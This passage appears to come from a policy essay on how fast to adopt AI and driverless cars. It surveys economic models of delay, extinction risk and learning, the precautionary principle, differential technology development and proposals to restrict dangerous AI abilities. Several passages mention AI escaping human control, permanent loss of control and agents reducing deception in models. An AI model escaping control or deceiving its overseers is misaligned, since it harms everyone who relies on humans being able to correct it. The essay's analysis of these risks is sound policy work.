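*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy, with generative AI in mind. In the model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, but every year without one makes it less likely. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's abilities.

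For a sector where the two technologies suit the work equally well, their rule is to adopt the new one when:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are what the new and old technologies produce in a year, so the left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the expected permanent loss, which is the chance that a disaster is coming at all (μ), times the yearly rate at which it would arrive (λ), times the chance that the sector would be stuck (η), times the value of everything lost afterward. The damage is δ times the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the two technologies' growth rates.

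In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would then be unable to switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If no disaster has happened after 20 years, the 20% chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. It therefore makes sense to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows, which leads to full adoption after about 40 years.

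Surprisingly, a more promising technology can call for a slower rollout. In the case where full adoption takes 40 years, output from the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one. If it grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. One reason is that damage grows faster when ability does. The other is discounting. At a discount rate of 4%, benefits that grow by 3.8% a year lose only about 0.2% of their total value if they start a year late, while a permanent loss that grows at the same rate is worth 500 times its first year's amount. With 2.6% growth, a year's delay reduces the value of the benefits by about 1.4%, and the permanent loss is worth only 71 times its first year's amount.

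Faster growth means a longer wait before adoption only in sectors where the damage would be large. By the same formula, the sectors with the least potential damage would adopt the faster-growing technology after about nine years and the slower-growing one after about 18. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth always speeds up adoption when the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

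The figures of 40 and 60 years also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is nothing to gain by switching at first. If it were already more than 25% better, the sectors with the least potential damage should adopt it immediately. But in the sectors with the most potential damage, no initial advantage would justify adopting it immediately. The case for treating sectors differently therefore depends less on this assumption than the number of years does.

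Left to themselves, companies would adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and they might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A single tax on AI would slow adoption in every sector without changing the order. A government could change the order by letting low-damage sectors adopt AI freely and barring the rest until a later date, though it would need some idea of the damage in each sector.

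### When only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) replied that this case for delay depends on how people learn about the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence of danger arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". This works for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in tests as in use, but he doubts that it works for technologies whose effects depend on how people respond to them.

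Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. For example, researchers can test whether a chatbot writes a passable essay, but they can't learn from that test whether students who grow up with one will learn less because it does their homework, or more because it tutors them.

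Gans finds that if people can learn about a technology's harm only by using it, and can then stop, a government should adopt it faster than if it could learn nothing. In the two-period example, a government that expected to learn nothing would deploy the technology only if the chance of harm were below 12.5%. With learning and the option to withdraw, deployment is worthwhile up to a chance of about 22%, because the government could withdraw the technology after a bad first period or keep it for another period of benefits after a good one.

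His conclusion is less simple when adoption is permanent. A government that would otherwise have gone ahead becomes more cautious, because it might learn through use that it has made a mistake it can't undo. A government that would otherwise have refused may accept a limited rollout to learn.

How limited the first deployment should be depends on how likely a small trial is to expose the harm. The example assumes that a 5% pilot is certain to expose it, which makes the pilot worth 8.75. Gans instead assumes that the chance of exposing the harm equals the share of full deployment, so a 5% pilot has only a 5% chance. On that assumption, the pilot is worth 2.4, less than the 4 from full deployment, and the best first step would be a rollout at about 64% of full scale. The 5% pilot beats full deployment if it has at least a 29% chance of exposing the harm.

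Gans's practical advice is more cautious than his model. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find the harms while they can still limit the damage. That is good advice if people learn a lot from small experiments, but in his model they learn very little.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, had already distinguished between learning from research and learning from development. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, though a few exploratory wells may be enough. But biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental decisions were like the forest example, but admitted that this was a question of fact. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that early use in a few sectors might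 teach people how to use a technology safely.

The answer for AI probably differs from one harm to another. Schools can try a tutoring program in a few classrooms and learn much of what they need to know. Researchers can test before release whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and it would be far too dangerous to find out from use. Gans's argument is weakest for catastrophes, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

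### How much risk of extinction would faster growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure he made up for illustration.

The society should keep using AI as long as:

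value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts a year's consumption at about $40,000, so the left side is about 6. The right side is larger, at 10% ÷ 1% = 10, so people should carry on until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years' consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Economists describe this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and there is a limit to how well off anyone can be, however much they consume. Measuring consumption c as a multiple of today's level:

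With γ = 1: 6 + ln c = 10, so c ≈ 55

With γ = 2: 7c − 1 = 10, so c ≈ 1.57

With γ at 1, the society runs the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it stops after four and a half years, when people consume 57% more than today, and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. With γ at 3, it accepts a 2% chance. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the rule falls to 5, and the society shouldn't use the AI for any of these values of γ.

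In Jones's second model, a society that adopts AI faces a single risk of extinction at the start instead of a yearly risk. If it survives, it gets the benefits of AI forever. If it declines to adopt AI, its consumption keeps growing by 2% a year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction the society should accept.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption and lives twice as long |
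|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption. Longer lives justify far more risk. If AI halved the yearly death rate and raised life expectancy from 100 years to 200, a risk of catastrophe above 25% would be acceptable even with γ at 3. Years of life gained from better medicine are the same kind of good as years lost in a catastrophe, so the gain doesn't shrink in value relative to the loss, as extra consumption does.

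Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings unlimited consumption but not longer lives, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more. If AI also brings longer lives, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. That figure partly reflects Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant, so a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster. In a simpler case with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling the length of lives justifies a risk of up to 50%.

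These figures are not advice to take a one-in-four chance of extinction. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he notes that many people think extinction is worse. Anyone who agrees with them should accept less risk than the table shows. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which could be much better than either taking the risk now or giving up on AI.

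The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reached a far higher figure by considering only people who are alive now. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With x as the chance that it kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life if:

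(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, whose existence is a large part of what people fear losing. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97% limit also comes from comparing building superintelligence immediately with never building it, and Bostrom's later calculations often favor a delay.

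### The precautionary principle

Some people think a society shouldn't have to know how likely a harm is before guarding against it. Under the mild form of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious damage. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed to a version of this, limited to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong form, nobody may go ahead with a potentially harmful activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

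The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the mild form but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form contradicts itself. Inaction and regulation also carry risks, so a rule against taking risks would forbid every choice. A city that applied it to driverless cars would have to ban them because they might kill people, and also ban human drivers because they already do. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people tend to notice the risks of a new technology and overlook the familiar risks it might reduce.

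*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes a similar point about human survival. Halting technological development is perfectly safe only if no dangerous technology exists already. If one does, further development may reduce the total danger by producing defenses sooner or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. This argument counts against stopping all technological progress, but a government could still speed up defenses and slow down the technologies they are meant to defend against.

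Sunstein accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes, which he develops in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He argues that governments should take even unlikely catastrophes seriously, and give up something to keep their options open when a loss would be permanent. Avoiding the worst possible outcome can be reasonable when people can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, the worst one is catastrophic, and preventing it doesn't require too great a sacrifice or create comparable dangers.

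Driverless cars don't meet these conditions, since researchers can measure how often they crash and injure people. Frontier AI may meet the first two, but people disagree about how much society would lose by preventing the harm. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from diseases and aging that superintelligence might cure. If he is right about the cures, a permanent ban would do enormous harm. A delay of a year or two would do much less harm and is easier to justify under Sunstein's principle.

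### Slowing down to make AI safer

Delay can give researchers time to reduce a danger as well as discover it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. Gan defines catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control. His figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its worked example, the group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if companies go at full speed and get through this period in 18 months.

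Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the danger below a fixed limit of roughly 1% a month and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up. Without new safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and the whole process would take roughly 17 months. The company has at most 30 months, so the regulator couldn't keep both promises if safety research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as estimated.

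One way to keep both is to spend the first months on safety alone and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power grows fourfold a year in the model, so a company that would have used half its computers to develop AI can start a year late, match that pace with an eighth of them, and use many of the rest for safety. In the least productive case where this plan still works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' AI services. In Jones's model with γ at 2, an 8% risk is still too high to justify faster growth, unless AI also makes people live longer.

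Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves AI safety, and Bostrom finds that the best delay depends on this rate. If research makes AI safer very quickly, a short wait is enough. If it achieves almost nothing, a long wait isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, unless the initial risk is so high that nobody should build the system at all. The longest waits make sense when the rate is between these extremes, and in most of his cases they last less than ten years. He favors reaching advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

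A government could also limit how fast a technology grows instead of pausing it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a cap on how much a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time, which combines the two sides of Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. The proof doesn't show where to set the cap, and a regulator would still have to be able to measure and enforce it.

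Companies may not slow down on their own, even when going ahead is bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which companies in a large enough market race to build human-level AI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. If real companies behave like this, their racing is no evidence that the risk is worth taking.

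### Where driverless cars and frontier AI fit

Driverless cars are close to the first row of the option-value table. Each crash does limited damage, crashes are common enough to count, and a company can withdraw its fleet, as Cruise did within weeks of one of its cars dragging a pedestrian. Irreversibility gives no special reason to prefer human drivers, because the deaths they cause are permanent too. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, the damage is smaller than the benefit, at least in the cities where Waymo has published results, so better cars should mean faster adoption.

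With a few hundred driverless cars, a city can measure an injury rate within months, but it can't learn how 50,000 would affect traffic or behave after an earthquake. For those harms, Gans's assumption that small trials reveal little is probably about right, and the city has to learn as the fleet grows. Withdrawing the cars will also get harder over time. If families sell their own cars, taxi drivers find other work and the city cuts its bus routes, taking driverless cars off the road could leave many people stranded.

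Frontier AI is harder to place in the table because its possible harms vary so much. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A loss of human control could be worldwide and permanent, which would put frontier AI in the second or third row, depending on whether researchers can detect the danger without building the system.

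Many people doubt that frontier AI belongs there. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations change slowly. That would leave time to notice and respond to harms. They would rather make society more resilient than strictly control who may build AI, which they worry would concentrate power. Gans thinks the harms people raise most often, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, resemble those once expected from computers and the internet.

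Some evidence suggests that AI will be adopted slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes how liability, regulatory approval and the need to reorganize work could slow adoption however capable AI becomes. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. But the review reports that people have taken up AI much faster than earlier technologies, and that advanced systems might help organizations overcome the usual obstacles. Slow adoption would also do little to protect against a system that escaped human control during development, before businesses had begun to use it.

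Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models now looked premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The lack of significant harm is good evidence against predictions that the next generation of models would be disastrous. It is much weaker evidence about systems far more capable than today's, because most people who fear those systems expected the earlier ones to be safe.

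The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could accept the risk under every assumption in Jones's table, but someone who puts it at 10% could accept it only if extra wealth hardly lost its value as people got richer, or if AI made lives much longer. Disputes about driverless cars are often about a probability too, but both sides can wait for data from the next hundred million miles of driving.

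## Which AI technologies to speed up and which to slow down

Driverless cars and frontier AI are fairly easy to tell apart, but most uses of AI fall somewhere between them. One way to sort these uses is by how each affects the dangers of the others, as well as by the good and harm it does by itself.

### Putting protective technologies first

Bostrom coined the term "differential technology development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because somebody would always get around a ban. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a little cheating does little damage, but it would be useless against a tiny robot that copied itself in the wild, because one breach could be fatal. But governments can influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom wanted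 vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before new biological weapons, so that defenses would be ready when people needed them.

Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help them deal with everything else, especially nanotechnology. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he restated the principle with more emphasis on slowing technologies that threaten human survival. By then he counted superintelligence among those threats, according to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's argument.

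In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. They suggest delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Anders Sandberg, one of the five researchers, explains the three kinds in his own chapter, also called *Differential Technology Development*. The seat belt example and most of the general examples below are his.

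| Class | What it does | General example | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates or worsens a danger | Research that makes a virus spread more easily | Heavier SUVs |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at a coal power plant | Devices that stop a car from exceeding the speed limit |
| Defensive | Protects people without changing the risky technology | Vaccines that work against a whole class of viruses | Seat belts and airbags |
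| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power instead of coal | Driverless cars instead of human drivers |

The classes overlap. A seat belt is part of the car, so it could equally be classed as a safety technology. The scheme is useful because it draws attention to protective technologies that a regulator might miss if it examined only the dangerous one. For example, cryptographers expect quantum computers to break most of today's encryption, so they are already developing encryption that those computers can't break. This work will be much more useful if it is finished before such computers are built.

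Governments have had some success at speeding up technologies. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total shipments doubled, so ten doublings cut it by about 89%. Early buyers, who paid more, therefore helped make later panels cheap. Sandberg also mentions the Manhattan and Apollo projects but considers them poor examples, because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

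Speeding up a good technology also needs less agreement than stopping a bad one. Suppose 20 laboratories could each build something that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them builds it is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same effect is helpful when the technology is protective. If each of 20 funders has only a 10% chance of seeing the value of a new defense, there is still an 88% chance that at least one will pay for it.

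A technology can also move from one class to another. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model of speed limits so that a harmful technology can become harmless as people develop safeguards, and they assume that wide use may slow this change. A government might therefore reasonably slow a technology in 2026 and speed it up in 2030.

### What d/acc adds

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto in 2023 with an essay called "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). He calls his position d/acc, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he says he wants to speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack and don't depend on giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, testing sewage for early signs of epidemics, and vaccines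 that any modern hospital could make from public instructions.

Buterin's main addition to Bostrom's idea is decentralization. He thinks that where attack is easy, people either live with constant danger or turn to a protector who then keeps power permanently. The protector may also be the source of the danger. Buterin's example is government-funded research on making viruses more dangerous, which he thinks may have caused the Covid pandemic.

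Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies included surveillance, which Buterin would mostly reject. By Buterin's standards, a driverless-taxi fleet does well on safety but badly on concentration of power, because one company controls all the cars.

However, spreading power can conflict with safety. Anyone can use a model whose weights are public, including people who want to remove its safeguards. Buterin's approach works best for things like air filters, which are hard to turn into weapons.

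Critics worried about AI told Buterin that society may not have time to build these defenses. If AI matches humans within a few years, they argued, governments must also slow down the dangerous technology. He found this the most compelling objection to his first essay. He would start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power sharply for a year or two.

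### Two proposals for drawing the line in AI

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes speeding up some AI abilities and slowing down others. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, describes the proposal as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. It objects to giving an international project a monopoly on all frontier AI, as many people have suggested, because this would block the most helpful abilities along with the most dangerous.

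The proposal would restrict AI only when the developer both uses more than a set amount of computing power to train it and aims to make it capable of either doing a meaningful share of AI research or chip design, or creating something catastrophic such as an engineered virus. AI research is included because AI that improved AI could make progress so fast that nobody had time to respond. Companies could either apply for permission to train large models or train them freely if they avoided the forbidden abilities. Forethought considers the first arrangement more restrictive and the second riskier.

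At the same time, governments would pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change, such as AI for forecasting, analyzing policies, negotiating treaties and teaching officials about new technology. Governments could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy a system that reached a certain standard. Forethought thinks companies would accept this approach more readily than a general ban, because they could still sell most kinds of AI.

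In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, sorts AI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks the danger lies in AI that has all three at or above the level of the best humans, and he wants governments to prevent anyone from building it.

Aguirre calls the rest "Tool AI". In a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, he considers systems with only one of the three properties the least worrying, such as a bot that bids in auctions or a program that only plays Go. Systems with two are more useful but take serious effort to manage. A driverless car is one of these, because it is autonomous and highly capable at driving but can't do anything else. He compares a tool that can hurt people to a chainsaw, and AI with all three properties to a pet tiger.

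He admits that curing all diseases would take longer without the forbidden systems, and he calls this a real drawback. He answers that humanity can wait and still get the benefits later, while a mistake might be permanent. This argument from option value has the same weakness here as elsewhere, which is that the people who die during the wait won't get the benefits.

The two proposals would often agree, but not always. Suppose a company trained a huge model that did nothing except design better AI chips. Forethought would restrict it, while Aguirre might allow it as a narrow tool. If a general, autonomous and highly intelligent assistant couldn't do AI research, Forethought's plan would allow it and Aguirre's would forbid it.

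Such an assistant may be impossible to build, which is a serious problem for Forethought. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and the skills used in programming, mathematics and planning experiments are useful in many other jobs. The helpful abilities on Forethought's list also seem to need wide general knowledge. A system that gives excellent advice on economic policy might need little extra training to become a good AI researcher. Forethought recognizes this danger. When one reader pointed out that the forbidden ability would be hard to define, Forethought replied that fraud is illegal even though no law can describe every fraud.

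Aguirre's plan has a similar problem, because all three of his properties come in degrees. A company could make a system slightly more autonomous every month without building anything obviously new. So his plan also limits computing power, which is easier to measure.

### Six tests

The following list combines these proposals with the earlier arguments about delay and irreversible harm. None of the people discussed here uses all of it.

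1. **Benefit.** How much good would the technology do, and how sure is anyone of that?
2. **Worst case.** How bad is the worst outcome that is at all plausible?
3. **Reversibility.** Could people withdraw the technology and undo most of the damage?
4. **Who bears the risk.** Do the people in danger also benefit, and did they agree to it?
5. **Early measurement.** Would a small trial reveal the harm before it became widespread?
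6. **Other risks.** Does the technology make other dangers better or worse?

It makes more sense to start with the worst case than to add up the answers, because a very good answer to one question can't always make up for a terrible answer to another. An ordinary comparison of benefits and harms is enough if the worst case is limited and people could reverse it or would notice it early. A technology whose worst case is catastrophic and permanent needs much stronger evidence of safety, however large the benefit.

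| Test | Driverless cars | AI medical diagnosis | AI help with biology | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Large if widely used, and measured on city streets | Probably large, but measured in simulated cases | Probably very large, through new drugs and vaccines | Possibly enormous, but speculative |
| Worst case | A whole fleet fails during an emergency | Many hospitals repeat the same mistake | An engineered pandemic | Permanent loss of human control |
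| Reversibility | Good while other transport survives | Good while doctors keep their skills | Poor once a virus or a model's weights are public | Possibly none |
| Who bears the risk | Passengers and everyone on the street | Mainly patients, who also benefit | Everyone | Everyone |
| Early measurement | Good for crashes, poor for traffic | Good, in clinical trials | Partial, in laboratory trials | Partial, and perhaps too late |
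| Other risks | Little direct effect | Might help detect outbreaks | Helps both attackers and defenders | Speeds up most AI, including safety research |
| Verdict | Speed up in stages | Speed up trials, then use | Speed up medicine, restrict help with weapons | Hold back, except for tightly controlled safety work |

Driverless cars do well on these tests mainly because Waymo's crash record is good and a city can stop the service. The tests also support expanding in stages, since nobody yet knows how tens of thousands of the cars would affect a city.

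The evidence for medical diagnosis is striking but less complete. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft AI in October 2026, describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If the emergency results carried over to real patients, the AI would correctly diagnose 33 more people in every 100 than physicians would.

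A medical AI system's accuracy in tests may not carry over fully to hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Trials with real patients can catch this kind of mistake, so governments should pay for more of them and approve the systems that pass. Waiting for perfect accuracy would be the same mistake as holding back a driverless car that is already much safer than a human driver.

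AI help with biology is harder to judge, because the same knowledge can produce a vaccine or a weapon. The best experiment so far found little immediate danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models, and found no significant difference in how many completed a core set of tasks.

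That is reassuring about those models and those users, but a trial of this size could easily miss an important effect. If 10% of unaided novices would have succeeded and AI doubled this to 20%, a trial with about 76 people in each group would fail to find a significant difference more than half the time. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, and AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower danger threshold, which concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons.

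Whether to speed up or slow down an AI technology depends on its use. Work on a program that designs vaccines should go faster, but a chatbot shouldn't explain to strangers how to make a virus more contagious. Companies can enforce that distinction fairly well while the model stays on their own computers, for example by giving certain abilities only to known laboratories, but they can't enforce it after publishing the model's weights.

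Automated AI research does worst on the tests, even though it could bring the most good. It would speed up every kind of AI, dangerous or not, and the danger could arise inside a company before customers had used anything. AI can't yet fully replace human researchers. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, though newer models did better.

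There is also a case for an exception. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found in August 2026 that AI agents at Anthropic could reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small models, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Under differential technology development, this is the sort of work to speed up. But an agent that is good at fixing models may also be good at making them more powerful, so the exception is safe only if someone outside the research team can check what the agents are working on.

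### Can anyone foresee which technologies are dangerous?

Sorting technologies into those to speed up and those to slow down assumes that officials can tell roughly what each will do. *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American policy organization, casts doubt on this. In 1964, some years after inventing the laser, Theodore Maiman called it "a solution seeking a problem". Lasers now read barcodes, carry telephone calls and cut tissue in surgery. The microwave oven began when an engineer's candy bar melted beside a radar component, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR began with curiosity about repeated DNA in bacteria. If the inventors couldn't foresee these uses, regulators surely couldn't have either.

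Even a disappointing technology can lead to a better one. Automatic telephone switches put many American women out of work in the 1930s, but engineers later built on them to make the digital switches used in modern communications. EIG would rather help displaced workers than steer invention. It also worries that large AI companies would end up writing the rules to keep smaller rivals out.

This is a good argument against trying to choose winners among harmless technologies, but a weaker one against restricting a particular danger. In 1995, for example, governments agreed on a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. They didn't have to predict barcode scanners to do this, and the ban did nothing to stop those scanners. Sandberg notes that armies have since developed weapons that dazzle people, which may partly get around the protocol,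 but interest in blinding weapons appears low.

Officials sometimes misjudge even the dangers. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radar waves. Soviet officials thought his work had no significant military value and let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to help design stealth bombers.

Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when a technology's danger follows from its defining feature. People could foresee that nuclear weapons would be terribly destructive because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, since people can watch the early versions. Driverless cars improve in small steps and spread slowly. Frontier AI has also improved fairly steadily, but it spreads within days of release. Sandberg thinks the approach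 works badly for general-purpose technologies because their effects are so mixed.

People disagree even about familiar technologies. The physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) gives several examples. A shield against nuclear missiles can defend a country but may also make it more willing to attack, because it has less to fear from retaliation. A device linking the brain to a computer might help people keep up with AI, or help a company control them. Bostrom once listed superintelligence as a protective technology. Nielsen suspects that opinions changed partly because public concern shifted from nanotechnology to AI.

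This is a reason to be less confident in any such sorting, including the table above. Nielsen recommends repeated assessments by independent people with different backgrounds. But his examples mostly concern long-term effects on war and politics, where a technology changes what other people choose to do. He has no doubt that flame-retardant building materials or safer aircraft reduce risk. The verdict on driverless cars also depends on an effect that people can count.

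A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but that is also when people know least about its effects. By the time they understand the harm, companies have invested, customers depend on the product, and changing it is expensive. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology*.

Collingridge recommended choices that people could easily correct later, rather than concluding that control was hopeless. This is the reason for asking about reversibility. A city can apply his advice to driverless taxis by keeping its buses running and granting permits for a few years at a time. Frontier AI has no equally simple equivalent, although a company that keeps its model's weights private can at least switch the model off. *Differential technology development* found that its approach could still help when a harmful technology was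 already widespread. Solar power, for example, became cheap long after the world had come to rely on coal.

### Would rivals go along?

A government that holds back a dangerous technology may let a less careful rival develop it first. This hardly matters for driverless cars, since Americans lose nothing if people in Shenzhen also have fewer crashes, but it matters a great deal for AI that might bring military power. Chinese companies now make the best models that anyone can download, and these are only some months behind the best American models.

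Sandberg finds that bans on technologies tend to succeed when the technology needs large and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce, though none of the bans he studied was completely effective. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked fairly well because the materials are hard to produce. Human cloning is rare mainly because hardly anybody wants to do it. In the 1990s the US government failed to contain strong encryption, which people could copy and send across borders.

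Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in that training the largest models takes huge data centers full of specialized chips, which inspectors can find and count. But it also resembles encryption, because almost every large company and government wants it, and people can copy a finished model as easily as any other file. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, accepts that a company could usually avoid a local ban by moving, so he thinks the prohibition has to be international. He would enforce it through the chips, since only a few companies can make them. Nielsen reports that people in the industry consider the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks a rival might need well over a decade to do it.

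This advantage may not last. Buterin points out that a California bill applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained an excellent one for about $6 million. He also expects any government to exempt its own military, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

A restriction can be worth having even if some people get around it. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on his house, which are useful even though they won't stop a determined burglar. How useful a restriction is depends on what the delay achieves. If a two-year lead lets careful developers finish important safety work before a careless rival catches up, then slowing the careful developers by three years could make everyone less safe. If nobody knows how to make the technology safe, arriving first gives no protection. Forethought hopes to reduce racing by sharing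 helpful AI with countries outside the project, so that they have less reason to build their own. That seems worth trying, but sharing tools such as economic forecasting won't remove the motive of a country that wants military power.

### Do driverless cars speed up frontier AI?

The essayist in The Argument treats driverless cars and superintelligence as separate technologies. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that such a separation could last, because he thought the parts of technology were so "intertwined" that only ending all technological progress would hold back the harmful ones (quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023).

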